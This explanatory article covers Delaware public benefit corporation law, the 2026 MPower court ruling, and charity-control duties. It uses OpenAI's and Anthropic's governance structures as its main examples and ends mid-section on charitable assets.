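# Public benefit corporations and nonprofit control in AI companies

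## What are public benefit corporations and nonprofit-controlled companies?

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose founding document names a benefit to people other than its owners. Its directors must balance the owners' financial return against that benefit and the interests of the people the company affects. A nonprofit-controlled company is one whose directors a charity can appoint and remove, however small the charity's share of the company's value. A company can be both, as OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has been since October 2025. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, is a PBC that no charity controls.

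Both forms depart from the way an ordinary company works, and the departures make little sense without the ordinary case.

### Stockholders, directors and the usual rule

Most large American companies are Delaware corporations, wherever they do business, so Delaware's legislature and courts make most of the rules that matter here. Founders create a corporation by filing a certificate of incorporation, or charter, with the state. The charter sets out the company's purpose and the kinds of stock it can issue. Investors who buy the stock become stockholders, who elect a board of directors but do not manage the business. The board hires the chief executive and oversees major decisions. In a solvent company, only stockholders can elect directors, remove them or sue them for breaching their duties. This is important in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's account of its own governance.

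A shareholder's voting power need not match their share of a company's equity. Meta has one class of stock with one vote per share for the public and another with ten votes per share for insiders. Mark Zuckerberg had majority control with 13.6 percent of the company's equity, according to Laster (2024) in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a ruling of the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate cases. A certificate of incorporation can separate control from ownership in this way for anyone, including a charity.

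Because directors make decisions about other people's money, the law puts them under a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for someone else's interests or for a stated purpose. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains that loyalty means acting in good faith for the corporation and its stockholders rather than for oneself, and that it also rules out breaking the law to make a profit. Care means gathering the important information before deciding. Under the "business judgment rule," a court will not second-guess a decision, even one that turned out badly, if a majority of the directors had no personal stake in it and the board made it carefully and in good faith. Directors therefore have wide freedom over how to pursue the company's interests, but much less over whose interests to pursue.

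A takeover fight in the 1980s shows where that limit lies. Pantry Pride and the private equity firm Forstmann Little both wanted to buy the cosmetics company Revlon. Pantry Pride offered $56.25 a share and announced that it would top any offer from Forstmann. Revlon's board accepted Forstmann's offer of $57.25 and agreed to terms that ended the auction. It did so partly because Forstmann promised to support the price of some Revlon debt, whose holders were unhappy that it had lost value. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors had breached their duty of loyalty. As Laster recounts the decision, directors may look after creditors, employees or customers as long as stockholders stand to gain from it. Once Revlon was for sale, stockholders had nothing to gain from protecting the debt holders, and the board's job was to get stockholders the best price.

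The qualification allows a lot of good behavior. For example, a board can spend heavily on safety if it believes that unsafe products would eventually drive away customers or bring lawsuits. The rule restricts the board when protecting outsiders would cost stockholders money without any return.

James McRitchie, a Meta stockholder, tried to widen the rule in the case that Laster decided in April 2024. He argued that most stockholders own shares in many companies, so a board that serves them should avoid harming the rest of the economy. Laster dismissed the suit, holding that directors serve stockholders as owners of stock in that one company, not as employees, customers or investors in other businesses. He accepted that a company can profit by leaving others to bear its costs, as a polluting factory does. But he said the remedy lay with the people who write certificates of incorporation,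 since Delaware lets them adjust what directors owe.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Twitter's 2022 sale as an example in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026). Even if Twitter's directors had thought Elon Musk was the wrong person to own a public forum, in his view they would have breached their duty by refusing an offer so far above their advisers' valuation. A public benefit charter is meant to keep directors from being forced to accept such an offer.

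### The public benefit corporation

Delaware's public benefit corporation (PBC) law took effect on August 1, 2013, according to the online casebook H2O's *Public Benefit Corporations*. The statute, the State of Delaware's *Public Benefit Corporations*, defines a PBC as "a for-profit corporation" intended to produce a public benefit and to operate "in a responsible and sustainable manner." Unlike an ordinary certificate of incorporation, a PBC's must name at least one specific public benefit and state in its heading that the company is a PBC.

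The law defines "public benefit" very broadly, as any positive effect, or reduction of a negative effect, on people, communities or interests other than the stockholders. The legislature's examples include artistic, religious, medical and technological effects. Two publicly traded PBCs are the eyewear maker Warby Parker, whose stated benefit concerns vision and eye health, and the insurer Lemonade, which builds charitable giving into its policies (CNA, 2026). Founders choose the benefit, and the law does not require an independent auditor to check that the company delivers it. Some companies also seek certification as "B Corps" from B Lab, a nonprofit in Philadelphia, but this private label is separate from PBC status.

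In most other respects a PBC is a normal company. Delaware's general corporation law applies to it except where the PBC provisions add to or change the rules. A PBC has stockholders, who elect the directors and share in the profits, and it can list its stock on an exchange. The main change is the balancing duty, which requires directors to weigh the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people the company affects, and the named benefit. According to Anthropic, the PBC form gives directors "legal latitude" to consider the public, but does not make them accountable to the public or give them a reason to use that latitude.

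### The charity, and the company under it

A charity is a corporation without stockholders or other owners, so nobody can collect dividends from it or sell it and keep the proceeds. The word "nonprofit" is slightly misleading, since a charity can charge for its services, pay salaries and end the year with a surplus. But it cannot distribute that surplus to insiders. Board members may not take a share of the earnings, according to Bizz Buzz's *From nonprofit idealism to corporate power*, and they must uphold the charity's mission. The charity must use its assets for the purpose written into its certificate, and if it does not, the state attorney general can go to court on the public's behalf.

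The term "public benefit corporation" can refer to two different kinds of organization. A California "nonprofit public benefit corporation" is a kind of charity, with no stockholders and a public or charitable purpose. A Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose owners expect a return. Readers of California legal papers therefore have to check which one the writer means. From here on, "PBC" means the for-profit company and "charity" means the nonprofit. Delaware law prohibits a nonprofit corporation without stock from merging with a PBC.

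A charity can, however, own stock in a company and hold the power to choose its board. Nonprofit control means having that power, regardless of the size of the charity's stake. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, in October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, a charity, held 26 percent of the company's equity, and Microsoft held roughly 27 percent. Yet the Foundation alone appoints every director and can replace any of them at any time, because it holds special voting rights that no other stockholder has.

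When a charity controls a company, the two boards have different duties. The charity's directors owe their duty to its mission, including when they use their power over the company. The company's directors owe the duties set by its legal form and certificate of incorporation. If the company is a PBC, they must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its certificate. The charity influences the company by choosing its directors, and because both sides know it can replace them.

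### Why AI companies use these forms

AI companies need more money than a charity can easily raise. Donors do not give on that scale, and a charity cannot sell stock in itself, so it has no share of future profits to offer an investor. Anthropic's listing on Nasdaq in November 2026 raised a record $81.3 billion, and a private sale of stock raised another $26 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

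At the same time, these companies tell the public that their technology is too consequential for profit alone to govern. Anthropic bases its argument on externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction. Customers and suppliers can bargain with a company over price and terms, but the general public cannot, and Anthropic expects AI to affect the public on an unprecedented scale, from economic disruption to threats to humanity as a whole. It adds that most daily decisions involve no conflict between public benefit and commercial success, and that it designed its governance for the rare and extreme cases where the two conflict. The law professor Maroussia Lévesque writes in *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026) that all the leading companies start from the idea that AI matters too much to leave to corporate incentives, but all end up resolving conflicts in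 favor of money. Lévesque includes Google, which is an ordinary corporation.

OpenAI's mission is to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity," where artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means AI that can do most work at least as well as people can. Anthropic's is "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity." CNA found both phrases in the companies' certificates of incorporation, which gives them legal weight. Anthropic's mission describes how the company will do its own work, while OpenAI's describes an outcome for the world, which the charity could in principle pursue by means other than selling AI.

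Both companies have changed the wording of their stated purposes. Willison (2026) noticed in copies of the filings that Anthropic's first certificate, from 2021, referred to the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity." According to Bizz Buzz, OpenAI removed a commitment to safety from the mission statement in its 2024 tax return, along with a phrase about being "unconstrained" by a need to make money for investors. That edit did not by itself change anyone's legal obligations, because a mission statement on a tax form is not a certificate of incorporation.

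The two companies reached their present forms from opposite directions:

- OpenAI began as a charity in 2015 and created a for-profit arm under the charity's control in 2019. On October 28, 2025 it completed a recapitalization that turned the arm into OpenAI Group PBC and renamed the charity the OpenAI Foundation. The two have the same mission, as OpenAI's chair, Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, announced that day.
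- Anthropic has had investors from the start. It organized itself as a Delaware PBC and then, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes, added a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company and elect part of its board.

### Four questions, and two kinds of accountability

In 1943 Justice Felix Frankfurter of the US Supreme Court remarked that calling someone a fiduciary "only begins" the analysis. A court still has to ask whom the person serves, what the person owes, how the person fell short and what follows from the failure. Laster used these questions to analyze the Meta case. A slightly altered set works better for comparing legal forms, since PBCs and charities differ so much in who can sue. The altered questions are to whom or what the directors owe their duty, what the duty requires, who can enforce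 it and what the enforcer can obtain.

Revlon shows clearly how directors' duties work in an ordinary company. The directors owed their duty to the corporation and its stockholders, and once the company was up for sale, that duty required them to seek the best price. Pantry Pride, the frustrated bidder, sued and won a ruling that Forstmann could not rely on the terms that had ended the auction, which was far more useful to Pantry Pride than an apology or a report.

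Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance stockholders' interests with other interests, but stockholders still enforce that duty, as in an ordinary corporation. A charity's directors serve a purpose and have no owners to satisfy, and a public official usually enforces their duty. A company can therefore place admirable duties on its directors but have weak means of enforcing them.

All four questions concern legal accountability, which means that someone can sue the directors or remove them. Directors also face practical accountability when someone can withhold what the company needs, above all money or labor. An investor can refuse to join the next round of funding, and an engineer can leave for a competitor. Neither has to prove that the board broke any duty. They don't have to care about the mission either, though some do, and an engineer who quits over a dangerous product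 puts pressure on the board to uphold it. One person can have both kinds of power, as an employee with voting stock does.

*Artificial Intelligence*, a survey in the *Harvard Law Review*, suggests that AI companies may have been "solving for the wrong variable" when they limited their shareholders' power. Special charters and mandates guard against lawsuits, activist campaigns and contested board elections, all of which come from stockholders. The survey argues that for a private AI company, the bigger threat to the mission may come from other groups in the technology industry. Anthropic's stock now trades publicly, however, and legal experts told NPR that commercial pressure on a listed company could cloud decisions such as whether to delay a risky model.

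## What does a public benefit corporation owe to investors, employees and the public?

A PBC's directors must take employees and the public into account, but only stockholders with a large enough stake can sue them for getting the balance wrong. Both rules come from sections 361 to 368 of Delaware's corporation law. Judges had written very little about them until July 2026, when a Delaware court ruled for the first time on what PBC directors owe investors in a sale of control.

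### Naming the benefit and warning investors

Section 362 requires a PBC's charter to name a "specific" public benefit but sets no test for how specific it must be. MPower Financing, the company in the July 2026 case, is a PBC that lends money to international students to study in the United States. Anyone with its accounts could count the students and the loans. Anthropic's benefit is much harder to measure, and its directors could defend very different decisions as ways of pursuing it.

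Several of Delaware's other requirements are meant to warn investors. A PBC must note its status on its stock certificates and in every notice of a stockholder meeting. If its name doesn't include "public benefit corporation" or "PBC", it must also tell anyone who buys new shares that it is one, unless it has registered the offering or its stock with federal regulators. Buyers in a registered offering can read about the form in the company's filings. For example, CNA reported that Anthropic warned in the filing for its stock market listing that its board might not resolve conflicts in favor of shareholders.

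### The balancing duty

Section 365(a) requires the board of a public benefit corporation to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the corporation's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. It doesn't rank or weight these interests or specify a method for balancing them.

An AI company's directors might have to decide whether to hold back a model that could help criminals write malicious code. A delay would cost stockholders revenue and deprive customers of a useful tool, but it would protect the people the criminals would have targeted. The company's named public benefit might support either choice, since a company that hopes to benefit humanity can argue for caution or for getting the technology to people sooner. Directors who honestly tried to balance these interests could reach either decision. A company can settle some of this in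 advance in its charter. OpenAI Group's charter, for example, requires directors to consider only the mission on safety and security questions.

### The safe harbor

Under Section 365(b), directors have no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by what the company does. The law treats directors as having met their duties to stockholders and the corporation if a balancing decision was informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve."

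The double negative makes the last condition very easy for directors to satisfy. A plaintiff has to show that no sensible person would have accepted the decision, so showing that most would have rejected it isn't enough. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) describes the provision as working like a business judgment rule written into the statute. PBC directors have the same protection that directors of ordinary companies have for most decisions, and they can lawfully pursue a wider range of aims under it.

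Under section 365(c), owning the company's stock doesn't by itself give a director a conflict of interest in a balancing decision, unless it would in an ordinary company. Without this rule, most founders and many investors' representatives could never use the safe harbor for disinterested directors. But the rule also means that a director whose fortune depends on the share price can still count as disinterested when weighing that price against the public interest.

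Section 365(c) also reduces what a successful plaintiff could collect. Delaware lets a company's charter free its directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under section 365(c), a failure to balance does not count as disloyalty or bad faith for this purpose if there is no conflict of interest. Directors who simply neglected the mission would therefore owe no damages if the charter has the usual clause. The same treatment applies to the rules on when a company may cover its directors' legal costs. A company can opt out in its charter, which exposes its directors to more liability. Without an opt-out, a stockholder who proved a failure to balance could still ask a court to stop or undo the decision, but only if the directors had also fallen outside the safe harbor.

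### The report every two years

At least once every two years, a PBC must send its stockholders a statement about how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. Section 366 requires the statement to include the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company did.

The board therefore sets the goals, chooses the standards for measuring progress and assesses the results. No outsider has to audit the statement, and the company doesn't have to publish it. A charter or bylaws can add requirements, such as annual statements, publication or the use of a third party's standard. Morrison Foerster, a law firm that advises PBCs, tells boards to treat the statement as a legal obligation rather than a marketing exercise. Section 366 sets no penalty for a thin or late statement,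 which probably explains the advice.

### Leaving the form

In 2020, Delaware made it easier for a company to stop being a PBC. Since creating the form, the state had required a supermajority of stockholders, well over half, to approve a switch between an ordinary company and a PBC in either direction. It had also given stockholders of ordinary companies that became PBCs a special appraisal right, which let them ask a court to value their shares and have the company pay them that amount. Lawmakers removed both provisions, according to Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026).

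A company can now stop being a public benefit corporation the same way it makes most changes to its charter. The board proposes an amendment, and the holders of a majority of the voting stock approve it, unless the charter sets a higher bar. Employees and the public have no vote. The company's public commitment therefore depends on the support of whoever controls the votes. This makes the special voting arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic important, since the statute doesn't provide them.

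### Where employees stand

The statute doesn't mention employees, but they are among "those materially affected by the corporation's conduct," along with customers, people who live near a data center and anyone else a decision affects closely enough. Directors must consider employees' best interests, but no more than those of the others in the group.

Employees still gain something compared with an ordinary company, where directors may look after workers only as a means of making money for stockholders. A PBC's directors can treat workers' welfare as a goal in itself. They could keep a research team that will never pay for itself, or turn down a buyer who plans mass layoffs, without arguing that stockholders will eventually profit.

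Employees can't enforce the board's balancing duty. If a PBC's board closes an office without considering the people who work there, those employees can't sue the directors for failing to balance their interests. Section 365(a) covers them, but section 365(b) rules out any duty to them on that account. They have the same rights under employment law and their contracts as they would at any other company. The statute doesn't give them a board seat or a copy of the biennial statement.

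An employee who owns enough stock can sue as a stockholder. Unexercised options may not count toward the required stake, because the threshold in section 367 is based on outstanding shares and an option is only a right to buy a share.

### How much stock a plaintiff needs

A stockholder who thinks that directors have harmed a company can often bring a derivative suit on the company's behalf, with any money recovered going to the company. In an ordinary Delaware corporation, a single share is enough because the law sets no minimum holding, according to the online textbook Open Casebook. For PBCs, Section 367 sets a minimum for every kind of suit to enforce the balancing duty. The plaintiffs must own, alone or together, at least 2 percent of the outstanding shares on the day they file. If the company's shares trade on a national exchange, the minimum is 2 percent or shares worth $2 million,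 whichever is less.

Two percent of a company's stock is worth $2 million when the company is worth $100 million. Above that size, stockholders of a listed company need only $2 million of stock to sue, however large the company grows. Stockholders of a private company always need 2 percent, so they need a more valuable stake as the company's value rises.

For OpenAI, which is still private, the 2 percent stake needed to sue would be worth about $17 billion at its March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, assuming for simplicity that all shares are worth the same. A thousand employees suing together would need an average of $17 million of stock each. The OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft each held roughly a quarter of the company after the recapitalization, so either could meet the threshold alone, but the Foundation has little need to sue directors whom it can replace.

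Anthropic's figure is far smaller because its stock is listed. It sold shares to the public at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to WFTV's *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*. Two percent of that would be $30 billion, while the $2 million alternative is about 24,100 shares, or one in every 750,000. Going public at that price therefore cut the minimum stake by a factor of 15,000. If the share price doubled, the number of shares needed would halve.

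A small pension fund, a rich critic, or a few dozen Anthropic employees with modest holdings combined could reach $2 million. But a critic who buys stock after a bad decision may not be able to sue over it, because Section 367 leaves in place the general rule that the plaintiff in a derivative suit must usually have held stock when the disputed transaction took place.

Listing therefore lets many more stockholders bring this kind of suit, but no one else. Someone harmed by an Anthropic model may have other claims against the company, but can't sue its directors for failing to balance that harm against profit. The new stockholders have no obvious reason to sue on that person's behalf, because most people buy stock to make money, and a suit that forced the company to be more cautious could lower the value of their shares. Some investors would sue anyway, and a $2 million threshold makes it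 much more likely that one of them will qualify.

Section 367's minimum ownership requirement covers only suits to enforce the balancing duty, so a stockholder with a single share could apparently still sue a PBC that failed to send its stockholders the statement required every two years.

### MPower's rescue

For years lawyers had to work out what the statute required from its text and from academic articles. The uncertainty put some companies off, and the online marketplace Etsy cited it in 2017 as one reason for not becoming a PBC. The first substantial guidance came from Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook of the Delaware Court of Chancery, in a dispute over student loans.

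MPower had lent more than $600 million to international students since its founding and seemed to be heading toward profit in late 2024, according to *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (Cook, 2026). Cook took these facts from the stockholders' complaint, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case at the outset must assume that the plaintiffs can prove what they allege.

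MPower's agreements with its lenders required it to have at least $17 million in cash on January 31, 2025, and it was going to fall short. In October 2024 it had hired an investment bank to raise up to $100 million by selling stock at more than $20 a share, but the effort failed. Two investment funds, Tilden Park and King Street, then stepped in. They already held nearly $109 million of MPower's debt and 25.5 percent of its common stock, and Tilden Park had chosen two members of the board.

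On January 20 the funds offered $15 million. On January 30, the day before the deadline, they raised the offer to $20 million and added a condition letting them exchange the debt they held for stock at $2.04 a share, later raised to $2.25. At $2.25, $109 million bought about 48 million shares, compared with about 7 million at the $15.50 a share MPower had sold stock for in 2021. After the exchange the funds would own nearly 85 percent of the company, and everybody else's share would fall from 74.5 percent to 15 percent.

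The board approved the terms the next day without agreeing to deal only with the funds, and the two directors Tilden Park had chosen did not vote. In February the board handed the decision to a special committee of three directors with no stake in the deal. MPower's chief executive and one of its outside lawyers recommended asking the stockholders to vote. One of Tilden Park's directors objected and suggested that the committee hire its own lawyers, which it did. The committee also hired a financial adviser, Gordian Capital, and told it to look for the same amount of money on terms that would dilute the other stockholders much less.

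Gordian opened the company's books to interested parties on March 6 and set a deadline of March 15. The plaintiffs said Gordian never approached obvious candidates such as Sallie Mae and SoFi, both large student lenders. A group of existing stockholders offered $20 million, and Gordian turned them away, though the complaint left out the terms of their offer. In mid-March, stockholders who together owned more than half of the company wrote to the board to object and ask for a vote.

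No vote took place. The committee approved the deal on March 28, and the funds agreed to lend $28.125 million. They also got the right to appoint seven directors between them and to veto new stock, new debt, mergers and the hiring or firing of managers.

Holders of nearly 30 percent of the common stock, above the 2 percent threshold, sued that August. They accused the committee's members of breaching their fiduciary duty and the funds of helping them do it. They asked for an injunction but dropped that request at the hearing in April 2026. Cook dismissed the rest with prejudice on July 29, so the plaintiffs can't file the same claims again.

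### Why the duty to get the best price doesn't apply

The plaintiffs relied on *Revlon*, the 1986 takeover case. Nobody disputed that the financing was a change of control or that *Revlon* would have applied to an ordinary company. Cook considered whether and how the rule applies to a PBC.

He answered it by separating two standards that Delaware judges have often treated as one. A standard of conduct describes what directors ought to do, while a standard of review describes how closely a judge will check whether they did it. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco explain in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that *Revlon* includes both. Directors who sell control must aim for the best value reasonably available to stockholders, and the court will examine whether they acted reasonably instead of deferring to them.

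Cook held that PBC directors cannot be bound to get stockholders the most money, because section 365(a) requires them to balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of other people. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, had reached the same view in a 2014 article that Cook cites. Even the plaintiffs accepted that the rule would need some modification for a PBC.

The closer checking might still apply, though. Selling control tempts directors whatever the company's legal form, since they may, for instance, want to keep their jobs or please a future employer. Cook suggested that a court could apply what he called "PBC" enhanced scrutiny, asking whether the directors' balancing fell outside the range of reasonableness. But he did not decide whether the test exists, because he thought the safe harbor ended the case either way.

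Lawyers disagree about how much weight later courts will give the point about price. Greco and Guarnera call it a holding. Morrison Foerster says that Cook did not rely on it and that it does not bind future courts. Morrison Foerster's caution has some force, because Cook rested the dismissal on section 365(b). Still, it seems unlikely that another judge would order PBC directors to pursue price alone, because that would plainly conflict with the text of section 365(a).

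### Why the safe harbor ended the case

To get past section 365(b), the plaintiffs had to allege facts suggesting that the committee's decision failed one of the section's conditions. They conceded that the three directors were disinterested, so the parties argued about whether the directors were informed. Cook noted that the statute doesn't define "informed." It might mean only that the directors avoided gross negligence, which in Delaware is close to recklessness, and the plaintiffs admitted they had no evidence of gross negligence. Or it might require reasonable efforts, judged more strictly because control was changing hands.

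Cook thought the plaintiffs would also lose under the stricter test. He reasoned that because PBC directors have to consider three kinds of interest, a plaintiff has to allege that they failed to inform themselves "as to the three interests." The complaint attacked only the search for a better deal, which concerned stockholders' money. According to Morrison Foerster, it used the words "public benefit" once, to describe what kind of company MPower was.

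Morrison Foerster reads this part of the reasoning as suggesting that a director could defeat such a claim by showing attention to any one of the three interests, though the firm advises directors to consider all of them. That reading would protect a board that studied the price carefully and never discussed the mission. But the complaint before Cook had left out two of the interests, so he may have meant only that plaintiffs must address the balance among all three. A court could easily distinguish a case in which a stockholder alleged that the board failed to consider the mission at all.

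The plaintiffs argued in a later brief that the committee had done no balancing at all. Cook rejected this because they had not said it in their complaint and offered no facts to support it. He pointed out that they could have used their right as stockholders to inspect the company's records before suing. Delaware's 2025 overhaul of its corporate law, which the state's supreme court upheld in February 2026, has since restricted the internal documents that stockholders can request, according to WHYY's *Delaware Supreme Court upholds controversial overhaul of state corporate law*. Board minutes generally remain available, and several law firms now advise PBC boards to make sure their minutes show that they discussed all three interests. Such minutes may make it harder for future plaintiffs to argue that a board did no balancing.

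Cook found the last condition the easiest to decide. He read "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" as the old Delaware test for waste, under which a deal is waste only if the company received essentially nothing for what it gave up. MPower got money it urgently needed, so it did not matter whether the price was fair.

The claim against the funds also failed, because they could not be liable for aiding a breach that legally had not occurred. The PBC safe harbor is therefore stronger than some other protections in Delaware law, which shield directors but may leave those who help them open to liability. An investor who pushes a PBC's board into a deal also benefits from the directors' protection. Gibson Dunn adds that the investor could still face a claim over its own conduct, for example if it controlled the company.

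### What the ruling left open

Cook left open a question about section 365(c), as well as the status of "PBC" enhanced scrutiny and the meaning of "informed." The section protects directors who fail to meet the balancing requirement only "in the absence of a conflict of interest," and it doesn't specify whose conflict counts. If only the conflicts of the directors who made the decision count, an independent committee can always claim the protection. If the whole board's conflicts count, one conflicted director might be enough to remove it. Cook discussed the issue only in a footnote because the defendants had not raised the section.

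He also mentioned, without adopting it, an older proposal by Frederick Alexander and colleagues. A court could check strictly whether directors had obtained the most total value from a sale, then defer to them on how to divide that value between stockholders and the public. This would stop directors from using the mission to excuse a badly run sale. But a judge would have to put a value on the public benefits, which would be hard for student loans and much harder for the long-term benefit of humanity.

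Gibson Dunn warns against reading too much into the decision. The plaintiffs had conceded a lot and had never looked at the company's records, and a better-prepared complaint could present a harder case. Cook sits on a trial court, and Gibson Dunn noted at the time that a higher court might review the ruling. No appeal had been reported by early December 2026.

Good process also helped the directors. Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* stresses the committee's independence, its separate advisers and its search for other deals. A board that skipped those steps might not get the same result.

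### Permission to serve the mission

The ruling helps directors who want to put a mission first, because they can now cite a judge's reasoning as well as the statute. Even before the ruling, some lawyers called the PBC form a "sweet pill," a play on the "poison pill" takeover defense, because it lets a board refuse a high bidder who doesn't share the company's purpose.

Suppose one bidder offers $100 a share for an AI company and plans to close its safety team, while another offers $90 and would keep the team. Directors of an ordinary company who have decided to sell for cash must take the $100. Directors of a public benefit corporation can take either bid. If they took the $100, the safety team and the public would have the strongest complaint but couldn't sue. A stockholder with enough stock could sue, but would be seeking a deal that paid $10 a share less. That stockholder would also have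 to show that the directors were conflicted or uninformed, or that no sensible person would have taken the higher bid.

The law firm Wachtell Lipton wrote on the day of the ruling that PBC directors "can and must" balance these interests, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations* (2026). There is now good support for the view that directors can do so. The statute also requires it, but that requirement has very little enforcement behind it.

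The duty can still influence directors who don't expect a lawsuit. Most directors try to follow the law, and a board whose lawyers insist on discussing the public benefit before each major decision may sometimes decide differently as a result. A company can also strengthen the duty in its charter by opting out of section 365(c)'s protection or by ranking the mission above profit for certain decisions, but the statute leaves that choice to the founders and stockholders.

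The MPower committee won under a law meant to let companies serve the public, and it never had to show that it had discussed students. The statute doesn't make any public official responsible for asking whether international students would be better or worse off under the new owners, and neither side had much reason to tell Cook. The plaintiffs wanted a better deal for stockholders, and the defendants wanted the case dismissed.

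## What does a charity owe to its mission, and who can enforce it?

A charity's directors must put its mission ahead of other interests, and a state attorney general can take them to court if they don't. The directors of a PBC such as MPower face neither constraint. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI adviser who campaigned against the company's restructuring, said in an interview with Lawfare that the law not only allows but requires a nonprofit to favor its purpose over shareholders.

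A charity's duty to its mission is much stronger than a PBC's, but very few people can enforce it. At OpenAI, attorneys general have mostly enforced it by negotiating, and no court has decided whether the charity kept to its mission.

### What the directors owe

Charity directors, like company directors, owe duties of care and loyalty. The duty of care is much the same for both, but the duty of loyalty must differ because a charity has no stockholders. *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) explains that charity directors owe their duties to the charity "in light of its charitable purposes."

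Some lawyers call fidelity to the charity's purpose a third duty, the duty of obedience, while others treat it as part of the duty of loyalty. Either way, the directors of a charity that trains guide dogs can't spend its endowment on a hospital, even if the town badly needs one and the directors wouldn't gain from it.

Delaware has no separate statute for nonprofits, so OpenAI's charity comes under the same general corporation law as the state's business corporations. What the charity owes to its mission therefore largely depends on the purpose in its certificate of incorporation. In *Denckla v. Independence Foundation* (1963), the Delaware Supreme Court said that a charitable corporation must not divert gifts to anything outside the purposes for which it was organized. The directors can choose among activities that fit those purposes.

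A vague purpose leaves directors a lot of choice. OpenAI's certificate originally committed the charity to research, develop and distribute AI technology that would benefit the public, and to seek to open source it "when applicable." Not For Private Gain (2025), a campaign by legal experts, nonprofits and former OpenAI employees, noted in an open letter that by April 2025 the stated purpose was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. If OpenAI kept a model's code secret, a critic could use the original wording to ask why open sourcing wasn't "applicable." Under the later wording, the critic would have to show that secrecy is worse for humanity, and OpenAI could reply that publishing the code would help criminals.

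The duty of loyalty is easier to apply when a director has money at stake. Charity law is stricter about directors' financial interests than PBC law, under which owning the company's stock doesn't in itself make a director conflicted. In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of California nonprofits and community groups, complained to the state's attorney general about OpenAI's dealings with the chipmaker Cerebras. According to ArcaMax, the coalition's letter listed Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, all current or former directors, as holders of Cerebras stock. The coalition called their holdings "evidence of self-dealing" and cited section 5233 of California's Corporations Code, which generally requires a charity's board to know about a director's interest, approve the deal without that director's vote, and conclude that the terms are fair and that it couldn't reasonably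 have found better ones.

The coalition would first have to persuade a court that section 5233 applies, because OpenAI's charity is a Delaware corporation. California can protect charitable assets in the state, but Aprill and colleagues think questions about a charity's internal affairs belong to Delaware alone.

### Where the profits can go

The ban on distributing profit to insiders applies to the charity itself. A company the charity owns can pay its investors, which let OpenAI raise billions of dollars from 2019 on. Investors bought interests in a for-profit partnership that the charity controlled. Their returns were capped, and the charity was to receive anything above the cap.

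Gonzalez Rogers (2026), in *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, cites an OpenAI representative's testimony that the cap was "north of $250 billion." The charity could therefore obey the ban and still let investors take the first $250 billion.

Federal tax law also requires a charity that puts its assets into a joint business to show that the business serves its charitable purposes. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has published an example of how to do this. In it, a university and a company that made interactive training videos set up a business to train teachers. Each owned half and chose three of its six directors, but the university kept the sole right to approve the curriculum, the materials, the instructors and the standards for passing. All contracts had to be at fair market value. The IRS concluded that the arrangement did not endanger the university's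 tax exemption.

A federal appeals court took a similar view when a Texas charity put all its hospitals into a partnership with a for-profit company. The court said it would presume that the partnership's work mainly served the charity's purposes if the charity kept control. OpenAI's for-profit arm had a different legal form, so OpenAI wasn't obliged to follow the IRS example, but Aprill and colleagues found that it had copied many of the safeguards. Its partnership agreement gave the charitable purposes priority over investors' profits. Another agreement advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation."

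Tax law also divides charities into public charities and private foundations, and regulates private foundations more strictly. They must generally pay out about 5 percent of their investment assets a year, and they usually can't own more than 20 percent of a business. The OpenAI Foundation has "foundation" in its name and holds about a quarter of a company, so some commentators assumed that these rules applied to it. Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* why it qualifies as a public charity.

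In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) put the OpenAI Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion. A private foundation of that size would have to give away about $10 billion a year, but the OpenAI Foundation has no required minimum. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* reports unease among other nonprofits about its giving and transparency.

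### Why the assets stay bound to the purpose

Ordinary companies can change their line of business and use their existing assets in the new one. A charity's directors can amend its purpose or dissolve it, but, as Aprill and colleagues point out, the assets it already has remain charitable either way. Delaware cases suggest that those assets may even have to serve the charity's original purpose rather than charity in general. Tax law requires a charity's certificate to provide that, if it dissolves, any assets left after paying its debts go to another charity or to the government for public use.

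California's attorney general relied on this principle when OpenAI proposed to restructure. In December 2024 a deputy attorney general told the company in a letter that its articles made its assets "irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purpose," according to CalMatters' *California is investigating OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company* (2025). The deputy also asked what the assets were worth and how OpenAI planned to transfer them.

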